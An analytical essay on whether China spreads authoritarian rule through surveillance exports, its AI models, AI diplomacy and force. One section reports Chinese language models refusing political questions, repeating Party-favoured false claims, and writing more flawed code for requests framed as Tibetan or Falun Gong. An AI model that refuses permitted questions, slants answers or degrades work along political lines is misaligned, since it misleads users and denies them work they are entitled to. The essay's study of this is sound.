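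The study is reasonable evidence that Huawei equipment helped autocracies control the internet. However, it compares countries that received recorded Huawei projects with countries that did not, not with countries that bought similar networks from Ericsson or Nokia. It therefore can't show what would have happened if the same government had bought from a European supplier.

### The case that buyers drive the trade

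Jessica Chen Weiss, who thinks China mainly wants security for its own regime, raised this problem in *Understanding and Rolling Back Digital Authoritarianism* (2020), before either study existed in its final form. She asked what politics in these countries would have looked like if they had relied on "old-fashioned methods of repression". She argued that demand for the tools and how governments use them depend more on local politics than on Chinese strategy. In Ecuador, an election in 2017 changed how the government treated a Chinese monitoring system installed in 2011. The new administration investigated the system's abuses and opened the records to the *New York Times*.

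The two statistical studies mostly support her view of motives. Carter and Carter found that population, low income and earlier Chinese aid predicted Huawei deals, while autocracy did not. Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese facial recognition, but that technology has more obvious uses for a police state than a phone network does. Their finding about unrest also suggests that many governments buy the technology when they feel threatened at home.

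Governments that buy Chinese surveillance technology have many other suppliers to choose from. Feldstein, a former American official who worked on human rights, found AI surveillance in at least 75 of the 176 countries he examined. American, French, British, German, Spanish and Israeli firms were also important suppliers. Saudi Arabia was buying city surveillance from Huawei, mass surveillance systems from the British arms maker BAE and facial recognition cameras from Japan's NEC. Spyware and other hacking tools come mainly from democracies. Of 528 such companies in 2016, three-quarters had their headquarters in NATO countries.

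Jili's *The Spread of Chinese Surveillance Tools in Africa* compares Ethiopia and Kenya, and finds that China went along with whatever each government had already chosen. Ethiopia's rulers rejected private internet providers in the 1990s because they wanted a state monopoly, and Chinese companies and banks helped them build one. Kenya opened its market to competition, and the same Chinese companies competed for contracts there alongside French, British, Indian and South African firms. That China didn't push Kenya towards state control suggests it wasn't trying to spread its own way of running the internet.

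Ethiopia's government also spied on activists, lawyers and political opponents with software from British-German, Italian and Israeli companies. The US National Security Agency gave it surveillance training and technology in return for help with spying on neighbouring countries. Since this support came from several countries, it is hard to treat Ethiopia's surveillance as evidence that any one foreign power was exporting its system of government.

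### Cheap equipment and state loans

The demand-side argument explains why governments want these tools, but not how they can afford them. In DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023), Jili says that Huawei sold its products in Africa for 20 to 30 percent less than Western competitors. Chinese state banks also lent governments the money to buy them. By his account, Ethiopia needed loans from China's Exim Bank to build the state-controlled network that the European and Israeli spyware ran on. Jili therefore attributes the spread of these tools to both supply and demand, and warns against romanticising African governments' freedom to choose.

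Feldstein makes a similar concession. He identified 24 countries where Chinese firms appeared to be the main suppliers of AI surveillance, and thought many of them could not have obtained advanced systems without China. This is the strongest reply to the argument that buyers would have gone elsewhere. Saudi Arabia could easily have found another supplier, but a poor government might have had to wait years or rely on informers and paper files.

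More recent evidence suggests that Chinese supply remains important in Africa. Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) describes a study by Britain's Institute of Development Studies, which found that 11 African countries had spent more than $2 billion on facial recognition and car-tracking systems, including over $470 million by Nigeria. Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries, according to Nyabiage in the *South China Morning Post*. Wairagala Wakabi, one of the study's editors, argues in CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent* that these systems help governments consolidate control, although officials usually present them as a way to fight crime.

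The researchers told Semafor that a typical package comes with a soft loan, which might require the buyer to use Hikvision cameras and a command centre built by Huawei or ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications firm. Some packages also include training, such as China's courses for foreign police officers. Beijing is therefore actively helping private companies sell abroad. But loans with such conditions also make commercial sense for a country that wants customers for its industries. A $71 million Chinese loan for rural internet in Kenya required the government to hire Huawei. That requirement shows that Beijing wanted Huawei to get the work, but it is little evidence of how Beijing wanted Kenya to be governed.

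Beraja and colleagues found that countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, which is some evidence against giving finance too much weight in explaining these purchases. But their measure covers aid in general, so it could miss a loan that specifically paid for cameras.

### What kind of export this is

China sells and helps finance tools that some governments use against their critics, and Huawei's equipment probably made a number of autocracies more repressive. Huawei employees in Uganda and Zambia also took part in the spying. These findings support the charge that China supplies tools of repression, but it did not impose them, because the governments wanted the equipment.

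There is also some evidence that China influences other governments by example. Venezuelan officials wanted an identity card like China's, and ZTE helped them build a system that records people's voting, party membership and use of social media. A Venezuelan adviser who later objected to the card said that "what we saw in China changed everything". Venezuela's government borrowed a Chinese method of control to keep in power a president who already faced strong opposition.

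The technology mainly harms people who already live under autocratic governments or in democracies too weak to restrain their leaders. Neither study shows that it turned secure democracies into one-party states, but helping a ruler like Museveni stay in power is still bad enough to deserve a response.

It is much less clear that the response should be a race to build more powerful AI. The Huawei data end in 2017 and the facial recognition data in 2021, so all these deals predate today's most advanced AI systems. Governments bought cameras and networks because they were available and affordable. More advanced AI could make such systems far more intrusive, as Amodei warns, but an American lead in the best models would not by itself make American equipment cheaper.

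Beraja and colleagues suggest trade rules like those for goods with both civilian and military uses. Feldstein wants limits on suppliers in democracies as well as in China, and penalties for companies that knowingly sell harmful products to repressive governments. A rule that applied only to China would have left Ethiopia's security services free to keep buying spyware from Europe and Israel.

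## Do Chinese AI models and AI diplomacy spread China's political rules?

Chatbots can affect what people know and believe more directly than surveillance equipment can, and many of the cheapest good ones are Chinese. These models could spread China's political rules if they bring Chinese censorship into other countries' schools and offices. Chinese officials could also spread those rules through diplomacy, if they persuade other governments to accept international AI rules that suit the Communist Party.

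Governments that buy surveillance equipment want to monitor people, but someone who downloads a Chinese model usually just wants a cheap model and gets the censorship as well. So the models could in principle bring Chinese controls to places where nobody asked for them, including democracies.

### How much the models censor

China's main regulation on generative AI, issued in 2023, requires companies to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent content that could subvert state power or harm the country's image. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama explain that companies must therefore keep politically sensitive material out of their training data. They must also filter the finished model's output, according to *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026).

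The regulation covers services for the public in mainland China and exempts those offered only abroad, so it doesn't require a Chinese company to censor its answers to a teacher in Kenya. But a company that trains a single model for every market will also censor answers abroad, unless it spends money to remove the censorship.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. Of the Chinese models, one from DeepSeek refused to answer 36 percent of the time and one from Baidu refused 32 percent of the time. OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3 percent of the time.

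Users can tell that information is missing when a model refuses to answer, but not when it gives a false answer. In July 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five Chinese models with false claims that favour Beijing. The models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60 percent of the time.

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The ratio doesn't show how common the problem is, because rates of 4 and 1 percent would give the same ratio as rates of 80 and 20 percent. The centre also isn't a neutral judge, because the Trump administration had instructed it in its AI plan to look for Party talking points in Chinese models. But Pan and Xu, who had no such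 instructions, also found a large gap.

How much a Chinese model censors can depend heavily on the language of the question. When the same centre later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. If other companies do the same, most foreign users will see much less censorship than Chinese users do.

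These tests mostly use questions that are politically sensitive in Beijing, so they provide little evidence of how the models answer questions about growing maize or writing code. But the slant does extend to some foreign subjects. Wang cites three European assessments that found that leading Chinese models gave distorted information about Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### What survives a download

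Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights"), run the model on their own computers and alter it. On a Chinese company's own website, a separate filter may delete an answer while the user is reading it. Running the model elsewhere avoids that filter but doesn't change what the model learned in training.

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek's R1 model without DeepSeek's own filters. R1 refused about 45 percent of requests to write software for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. When CrowdStrike said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share of answers with serious security flaws rose from 19 to 27 percent. CrowdStrike thinks this was probably a side effect of political training rather than deliberate sabotage. Even so, customers who thought censorship affected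 only history questions would not expect it to affect code.

Retraining can remove much of the slant. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity had experts list about 300 topics that R1 censored, then trained the model further on some 40,000 prompts about them. Perplexity reported that the new version answered freely and reasoned as well as before. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager and colleagues found that a version of Perplexity's model resisted censorship, but that some of the Party-aligned refusals came back when they compressed it to run on cheaper hardware. Developers with little money are the most likely to use compressed models and the least able to check whether the refusals have returned.

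Most developers have little reason to remove a Chinese model's bias. A business that uses a model to summarise invoices, for example, has no reason to care how it answers questions about Tiananmen. Wang describes research by the China Media Project, which found that some companies using a DeepSeek model abroad had tried to remove its bias, sometimes without success, while others hadn't tried.

The most worrying case comes from Uganda, where developers built a chatbot for local languages on top of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. According to the same research group, it repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and also softened criticism of Uganda's government. If the softening came from Qwen, Chinese training may make models more deferential to governments in general, which would help any autocrat. But it could also have come from the Ugandan developers' data, or from the caution that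 many companies train into chatbots. Researchers could test this by retraining an American open-weight model on the same Ugandan data and asking it the same questions.

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so an autocrat could also retrain an American one to praise him. Chinese companies have shown other governments that a censored chatbot can still be useful and popular. That example may matter more in the long run than DeepSeek's particular answers about Xinjiang.

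### How widely people use them

People had downloaded Qwen models nearly one billion times by August 2026, according to Chatham House. The number of users is smaller, because one developer may download several versions and automated systems download the same files repeatedly. Wang, citing a Chinese business newspaper, reports that Chinese models accounted for more than half of "global token use" in February 2026 (a token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes). That figure probably describes use on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. If so, it leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Gemini directly.

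In January 2026 Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek had 56 percent of the market in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. American companies restrict their chatbots or don't offer them in those countries, and all three already had authoritarian governments that censored information. DeepSeek's share was also growing in parts of Africa, where its low price matters more.

Chinese models are common enough for their slant to matter. If millions of students get evasive answers about Tiananmen, it will help Beijing's reputation and leave those students worse informed. But as with Chinese state media, a better opinion of China doesn't necessarily change how their countries are governed.

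### What China's proposals ask of other countries

Diplomacy gives China a more obvious way to influence governments. In October 2023 it launched its Global AI Governance Initiative, which says that countries should respect each other's sovereignty and laws when they supply AI abroad. It also opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' social systems. Taken literally, this would forbid China from using AI to impose one-party rule, as well as forbidding Amodei's idea of using AI to weaken autocracies from the inside. The latter is probably closer to what Beijing meant.

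In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a longer, thirteen-point document, published by Xinhua as *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It calls AI "an international public good" and covers topics including computing infrastructure, data standards, safety and help for poorer countries. It treats the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI and supports developing countries in pursuing AI "in line with their national conditions". It also urges countries to protect personal privacy, but Wang notes that it does not mention freedom of expression or access to information.

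Li also proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela among them, but also Brazil and Serbia. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives Signing the* (2026). WAICO had 38 members by mid-August.

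The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and to "beneficial, safe and fair" AI, according to the summary in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source AI. WAICO has hardly begun, since China became the first member to ratify the agreement only in November 2026, and its foreign ministry was then still discussing preparations to set the organisation up, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

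In a speech in Shanghai the day after the signing, Xi called for openness, human control of AI, learning between civilisations and a central role for the United Nations, as The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* recounts. He also objected to "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint about American limits on selling AI technology to China. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, and AI centres run jointly with regional groups such as the African Union and the Arab League.

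The offer of 1,000 places a year is small by China's standards, less than a tenth of the yearly number of foreign officials in the training files that Yau obtained. The courses may still matter if they reach the people who write their countries' AI laws. *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (Mbachu, 2026) describes trainees from Indonesia and Laos at a college in eastern China learning about industrial automation "along with the Chinese perspective on AI". This sounds much like the mixture of technical teaching and mild advertising on the older courses.

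Neither the Action Plan nor the official summary of the WAICO agreement calls for countries to adopt one-party rule, censor their press or stop holding elections. Neither offers better terms to governments that do. When China proposed the organisation in 2025, an official said any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

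China does attach political conditions elsewhere. In a cooperation plan for 2025–27 that Wang quotes, African governments accept the one-China principle, which rules out recognising Taiwan as a separate country, and offer China "firm support" on its core interests. These commitments restrict their foreign policy, but a country can make them and remain a democracy.

### What sovereignty protects

Critics worry more about what these proposals leave out. Wang argues that China's constant emphasis on sovereignty makes it seem normal to put national law before international human rights standards. Suppose an autocrat orders an AI company to stop its chatbot from discussing an opposition leader. Under a rule that companies must simply obey local law, the company has no grounds to refuse, and other governments have no grounds to complain. The autocrat could give that order without China's help,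 but would face fewer consequences under such a rule.

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama also think that China's proposals could spread its approach to censorship. They ranked six major AI powers on how well their policies protect free expression in AI, and put the United States first and China last. They criticize democracies too, objecting to vague European rules on harmful content and to American state laws against political deepfakes, one of which a federal judge struck down. They want democracies to respond to China by offering better rules centred on free expression.

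Technical standards could spread political rules more directly. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a safety test from a Chinese government think tank that includes a category for "sensitive politics", such as territorial claims and historical issues. If another country copied that test, an American company might have to censor its model to sell it there, while a Chinese model would already comply. This is the most convincing way that Chinese diplomacy could spread China's political rules, so WAICO's work on standards is worth watching. But WAICO has yet to produce any standards, and a test for Indonesia, for example, would have to list the subjects that worry the Indonesian government.

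Wong and Fedasiuk mainly fear that American companies will lose sales and influence. They want Washington to take part in international bodies and shape the rules itself. A faster American model wouldn't give the United States a vote in an organisation it hasn't joined.

Most of the sovereignty language is also much less unusual than it sounds. The UN Charter is founded on the sovereign equality of states, and many former colonies care about that principle for reasons unrelated to the Communist Party. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) notes that the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI, development and sovereignty by consensus in 2024. A few months earlier, China had co-sponsored an American resolution that called on countries to respect human rights in AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the Shanghai conference and called WAICO a "natural development"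 of China's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

The language can still do harm, since governments that abuse their citizens have long used sovereignty as an excuse. But other governments' support for this language is poor evidence that they want China's system.

Wang also cites international commitments that China has declined to make, and some of these examples are better than others. In 2024 China refused to endorse principles for military AI that dozens of countries supported. In 2026 it stayed out of a similar declaration, but so did the United States. Wang's complaint that China didn't sign the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024 is unfair, because only the Council's members, the European Union and other states that had helped to draft the treaty could sign it, and China wasn't among them.

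Basu accepts that China wants global rules to mirror its own authoritarian ones, but doubts that developing countries will accept them. Basu thinks these countries mostly want technology and training, and that many also see value in human rights safeguards. When Basu wrote this in May 2026, developing countries had not yet backed China's proposed organisation. The 38 signatures since then show that Basu underestimated its appeal, though it is easy to join a body with few known obligations. China has had trouble getting countries to accept stricter commitments. China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in space in 2008 and revised it in 2014, but The Strategist observes that few countries have backed it.

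China's diplomacy is therefore good evidence that Beijing is shaping norms, but there is much less evidence that it is using these bodies to turn democracies into autocracies.

### China's limits on its own AI exports

Money explains a good part of this activity. In the year to June 2026, China's monthly semiconductor exports rose 122 percent in value and its computing equipment exports rose 53 percent (Tan 2026, *China wants the world to use its AI*). A country that runs Chinese models is a likely customer for Chinese chips and cloud services.

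Beijing is also considering keeping some of its best AI at home. According to Tan, regulators met Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies in the summer of 2026 to discuss limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open-weight ones. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft would restrict overseas deployment of some models. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

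These controls are evidence against the idea that China is trying to spread its political system by getting people abroad to use as much of its AI as possible. A government with that aim would want its most attractive models to be the most widely used. Beijing seems to see them at least partly as valuable secrets that rivals might copy or use against it.

The draft's exemptions weaken this evidence considerably. The draft doesn't cover foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. It also exempts technology that companies have already made public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. China could therefore hold back its most sensitive technology while people all over the world still use its chatbots.

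The controls could make censorship abroad worse. People who download a model can retrain it, as Perplexity did, but people who use it on a Chinese company's servers get whatever filters the company applies, and the company can change them at any time. If the final rules push foreigners from downloads to Chinese servers, Beijing would have more control over what they read. However, the reported reasons for the controls are security and competition, and the draft treats open-source exports more leniently, which suggests the rules may not push foreigners away from downloads.

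### The American export programme

The United States has its own AI export programme. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support exports of complete American AI packages, which include chips, data centre equipment, models, security measures and applications. Groups of companies propose a package and name the countries they want to sell it to, and the government can help with loans and loan guarantees. The government has also announced plans to send "Tech Corps" volunteers abroad to help people adopt American models.

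American models are much freer than Chinese ones to discuss politics, including American politics, so the two programmes don't offer users the same thing. But Washington doesn't choose its customers by how they are governed. In November 2025 it allowed state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips each. Both countries are monarchies that jail critics. Mbachu describes an American-sponsored centre that teaches young people about AI in Burkina Faso, where soldiers seized power in 2022. Doing business with autocrats, like training police, doesn't by itself show that a government wants more countries to become autocracies.

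Washington also limits access to its best AI. According to Tan, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, then eased the restrictions on one model after the company added safeguards. Both governments want other countries to depend on their technology but are nervous about sharing the best of it.

The United States may turn out to be stricter than China about loyalty. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the administration was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they couldn't belong to both the American and Chinese camps. The American camp is Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and AI models. Under that rule, a democracy such as Brazil would have to leave WAICO before joining Pax Silica, which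 already includes Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

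## Would China impose its system if it had a decisive lead in AI?

China's training courses, cameras and chatbots mostly reach people through governments and companies that want them. People who fear conquest worry about what China would do to countries that refuse, so the best evidence is how the Communist Party has used force and covert interference since 1949. It has used both to try to change political systems, but since the 1980s it has done so almost entirely in places it considers part of China.

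### Exporting revolution under Mao

*Peking's Support of Insurgencies in Southeast Asia* (Cohen, 1973), a CIA study declassified in 2007, describes how Mao's China kept up friendly diplomacy with Burma and Thailand while helping communist rebels there. In north-east Burma, Chinese army officers in effect commanded a rebel force of 4,000 to 5,000. About 200 former Chinese soldiers joined the rebels in northern Thailand in November 1971. Radio stations in China broadcast instructions to insurgents in Burma, Thailand and Malaysia.

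Cohen found that Beijing, not the guerrillas, pushed to revive these insurgencies, which had nearly died out in the 1950s. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told Mao in 1965 that each communist party should decide for itself whether to start a guerrilla war, Mao replied, "We must stimulate."

China also supported communist movements in Malaysia, Singapore and Cambodia. In 1968 the Malayan communists ordered their members to overthrow the governments of Malaysia and Singapore, according to BiblioAsia's *Red Terror*. Mao was central to China's alliance with the Khmer Rouge, according to a Wilson Center publication. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979 and killed well over a million people.

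Cohen considered several motives, including pressure on neighbours and rivalry with the Soviet Union, and concluded that the main one was Mao's ideology. Supporting the rebels was damaging China's diplomacy, yet Chinese officials refused to promise Burma or Thailand that they would stop, though they had readily promised this to Ethiopia and Zaire in return for diplomatic recognition. Myšička's *Chinese Support for Communist Insurgencies in Southeast Asia during the Cold War* (2015) gives more weight to security, because the rebels also weakened governments friendly to the United States.

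Cohen predicted that China would probably drop the policy after Mao's death, and it did. Deng Xiaoping, who led China from the late 1970s, needed Thailand's help against Vietnam, and the Thai rebels' radio station went off the air in 1979. According to Myšička, China later stopped supporting insurgencies abroad altogether. Many people doubted at the time that the change would last, and the Christian Science Monitor's *China's insurgency letup* (1981) asked whether it was "just a ploy". China has since become far richer and better armed without going back to sponsoring communist revolutions, which suggests that it was not. China still has close ties with armed groups in Myanmar (formerly Burma), but it mainly uses them for influence along the border.

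Mao's beliefs overrode China's diplomatic interests for years, and nobody around him could stop it. Something similar could happen under Xi, who has concentrated more power in his own hands than any leader since Mao.

### Wars and borders

Chinese troops have also fought in Korea, India and Vietnam, but China didn't install a new government in any of these countries. In Korea, it rescued an existing communist government and withdrew its troops in 1958. In 1962 it defeated India in the Himalayas, then pulled back from most of the land it had taken. It attacked Vietnam in February 1979 and left a month later, according to *The Third Indochina War*. The Soviet Union, by contrast, installed communist governments in Eastern Europe. But China was probably too weak to occupy India or Vietnam for long.

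The best systematic evidence comes from China's territorial disputes. The political scientist M. Taylor Fravel examined all 23 that China had between 1949 and 2005, in *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation*:

| Type of dispute | Number | China offered concessions | Settled by 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homeland (Taiwan, Hong Kong, Macao) | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Land frontiers | 16 | 16 | 14 |
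| Offshore islands | 4 | 1 | 1 |

In most of the territorial disputes it settled by compromise, China got less than half of the land. It dropped nearly all of a 28,000-square-kilometre claim against Tajikistan, a far weaker country, and kept about 1,000. But it made no concessions over Taiwan, Hong Kong or Macao, and Britain and Portugal agreed to hand over the last two.

Fravel argues that China tended to compromise over territory when its rulers faced unrest at home and wanted their neighbours' help in suppressing it. In the 1990s China gave up land to Kazakhstan while it was worried about Uyghur separatists in Xinjiang. In return, Kazakhstan helped with the repression by sending suspected separatists back to China, dissolving political parties and closing newspapers.

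### Tibet, Hong Kong and Taiwan

China has been much harsher in places it regards as its own. Tibet had governed itself for almost four decades when Chinese troops entered in 1950. In 1951 Beijing promised not to alter Tibet's political system, but after a revolt in 1959 it dissolved the Tibetan government and imposed its own.

Hong Kong followed a similar path. In 1984 China promised Britain that the city would keep its own system for 50 years after the 1997 handover. After the mass protests of 2019, Beijing imposed a national security law. Human Rights Watch's *Hong Kong* finds that Party bodies reporting to Xi now decide the city's policies, and that 27 of Hong Kong's 90 lawmakers also sit in mainland China's legislature or its main political advisory body. In September 2026, Chinese state media reported, a court sentenced three former leaders of a pro-democracy group to five to seven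 years in prison for inciting people to end the Party's leadership (Chen, 2026, *‘Hong Kong Alliance’ fined HK$1.5m, three former leaders jailed*). Two months later the activist Joshua Wong received a second long sentence, of ten years (Lau, 2026, *Hong Kong democracy campaigner Joshua Wong handed another 10 years in jail*).

In both places Beijing promised to leave the political system alone, then broke its promise when it felt threatened. Other governments should remember this when China promises not to impose its system on them. Hong Kong's government replied in an October statement that the city is "an inalienable part" of China and that Britain has no right to supervise it (HKSAR Government, 2026). Britain did give up sovereignty in 1997. That doesn't make the imposition any milder for people in Hong Kong, but it makes Hong Kong weaker evidence of how China would treat countries it doesn't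 claim.

Taiwan is the most important case. It is a democracy of about 23 million people that the Communist Party has never governed, and Beijing refuses to rule out taking it by force. Whatever one thinks of China's legal claim, annexation would almost certainly impose the Party's rule on people who don't want it.

Beijing also targets critics in countries it doesn't claim. Hong Kong Herald's *UK jails Chinese-Brits for spying on Hong Kong dissidents for Beijing* reports that in June 2026 a British court jailed a former British border official and a retired Hong Kong policeman for "shadow policing" on China's behalf. This was covert interference in a democracy, and it frightened people who had fled there for safety. Its aim was to watch and intimidate China's opponents, a much narrower goal than changing how Britain chooses its government.

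### The case that China is not a missionary power

The critic who sorted the advocates' warnings into three fears thinks the conquest fear is unfounded, because China has little history of using force abroad to spread an ideology. The argument rests on a string of historical claims and figures, some of which are wrong:

| Claim | How it holds up |
| --- | --- |
| China has never attacked a country that it doesn't border | False. A Chinese fleet fought in Sri Lanka in the 15th century. Communist China's troops captured Seoul in 1951, and its navy fought South Vietnam in 1974. |
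| China has never tried to overthrow a foreign government covertly | False, as its support for rebels in Burma and Thailand shows. |
| China has one overseas base and one defence treaty | Roughly right. Djibouti is the only base that Beijing acknowledges, but China also paid to expand a Cambodian naval base that its forces use. The treaty is with North Korea. |
| China promises never to use nuclear weapons first | True, but the promise doesn't cover other weapons. |
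| China spends 1.7 percent of its GDP on its armed forces, and America 3.4 percent | About right, but China's economy is so large that its military budget is still the world's second biggest. |
| Foreign aid is 0.07 percent of GDP in China, 0.8 percent in France and 1.2 percent in America | The Western figures are too high. In 2023 France gave about 0.5 percent of its national income and America about 0.24 percent. The 1.2 percent looks like aid's share of the American federal budget. |

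A weaker version of the argument holds. America and the Soviet Union repeatedly intervened far from home, partly to spread their own systems, and China has done little of this since the 1980s. Henry Kissinger drew the same contrast in *On China*, where he called American exceptionalism missionary and wrote that China "does not proselytize". That is too generous to China's past, since Chinese officers were commanding rebels in Burma when Kissinger was visiting Beijing in the early 1970s.

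Some readers objected that it isn't reassuring that China has attacked only its neighbours, since a state that wanted to conquer the world would start next door. The Mongols conquered much of Eurasia by moving from one neighbour to the next. This objection answers the point about distance well, but it doesn't explain why China gave so much disputed land to weak neighbours.

Another objection is that China lacked the means, since a country without a strong navy can't overthrow governments across an ocean even if it wants to. The critic accepted that this might be right and offered an example. In 1895 a European might have dismissed the United States as a distant country with a tiny army. Three years later the United States defeated Spain and took Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines.

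The example is less surprising than it sounds, because by 1895 the United States had already taken about half of Mexico's territory in a war and driven Native American nations off their land. In 1893 American marines had landed in Honolulu while local businessmen overthrew Hawaii's queen. A European who had studied America's record would have seen the danger, which is a reason to take China's record seriously too.

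### How much restraint can prove

A weak state may behave in much the same way whether its aims are limited or huge. Chinese foreign policy after the Cold War followed a maxim usually translated as "hide your strength, bide your time". A country that only wanted to get rich in peace could adopt that maxim, and so could one that planned to dominate others later. Peace also benefited China greatly, so its leaders had selfish reasons for restraint whatever their long-term aims.

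Some illustrative numbers show how little this kind of restraint should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone begins with a 25 percent estimate that China has wide ambitions, meaning that it would impose its system on many countries if it could. Suppose also that an ambitious China would have been as restrained as the real one with a probability of 70 percent, because aggression would have been foolish while it was weak. For a China with limited aims, the probability is 90 percent. The new estimate is then:

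(0.25 × 0.70) ÷ (0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.90) = 0.175 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 21 percent

China's decades of restraint have lowered the estimated probability that it would impose its system by only four percentage points. Someone who started at 60 percent would end at about 54 percent, so two people who start with different estimates can study the same record and still disagree almost as much as before.

Restraint would be stronger evidence of limited aims if China kept it up after becoming much more powerful. If an ambitious and powerful China would hold back only 30 percent of the time, seeing it hold back would lower the estimated chance that China is ambitious from 25 percent to 10 percent. Aggression would be stronger evidence than restraint even under the original numbers. An ambitious China would have had a 30 percent chance of breaking its restraint and one with limited aims a 10 percent chance, so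 seeing it happen would raise the estimate from 25 percent to 50 percent.

*The Three Nevers* (McVann, 2026) argues that invading Taiwan would require China to do three things without precedent in military history. If that is right, even a leader who badly wanted to invade would probably wait, so the lack of an invasion so far tells us little about what Beijing would do if AI made one easy. China's preparations tell us more. *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (Shugart, 2026) describes civilian ferries modified to launch amphibious armoured vehicles, and equipment for landing forces without a port. But outsiders can also read too much into military activity. A surge in the Western Pacific in October and November 2026 made headlines, though *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't* (Yang, 2026) says it was probably several overlapping operations and not one coordinated exercise.

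### Do a state's aims grow with its power?

China's past can't settle the question, so people turn to general theories of how states behave. One theory is that countries want more as they become able to get more. Many historical cases support this. After 1945 the Soviet Union remade Eastern Europe's governments, and America helped write a democratic constitution for occupied Japan. The two had opposite ideologies, but both used overwhelming power to remake other countries' political systems.

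America's nuclear monopoly is a partial counterexample, because America didn't use it to overthrow the Soviet government. But America had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe, so the monopoly was well short of a decisive lead.

China fitted the theory badly until about 2005. Fravel found that it had issued no new territorial demands in the previous two decades, although its power had grown enormously, and that it compromised in eight disputes during the 1990s. In *Power Shifts and Escalation*, Fravel (2008) found that China had used force in six of its 23 disputes, usually when it thought its position was weakening. Its more recent behaviour around Taiwan seems to follow the same pattern. According to Chan, Chinese air operations near the island often intensify after events that Beijing thinks undermine its claim.

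Evidence since then fits the theory better. China's growing tolerance of risk, as Doshi and colleagues describe it, mostly concerns old claims that it can now enforce. But in 2020 China also claimed a wildlife sanctuary in eastern Bhutan that, according to Bhutan, had never come up in decades of border talks. The sanctuary is small, but the claim is the kind of new demand that Fravel had not found.

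The main rival theory is that regime security drives what China does. It explains Hong Kong, the spying in Britain and the deal with Kazakhstan better than a general appetite for power does. It also fits Kang, Wong and Chan's finding that China's leaders worry mostly about trouble at home. But if unrest at home made China more willing to compromise with its neighbours, an AI police state with no unrest to fear would have less reason to do so.

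### What a decisive lead would change

Each theory predicts something different about how China would use a decisive lead:

| Main driver | Taiwan | Neighbours with a territorial dispute | Distant democracies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed territorial aims | Annexation | China enforces its existing claims | Trade and ordinary diplomacy |
| Regime security | Annexation | China demands that they expel American forces and Chinese dissidents | China punishes criticism and helps friendly rulers |
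| Aims that grow with power | Annexation | China makes new claims | China dictates policy and perhaps chooses governments |

All three predict that Taiwan would lose its democracy unless Beijing settled for less than direct rule. Anyone who thinks a decisive Chinese lead would be harmless has to explain why Taiwan would be spared.

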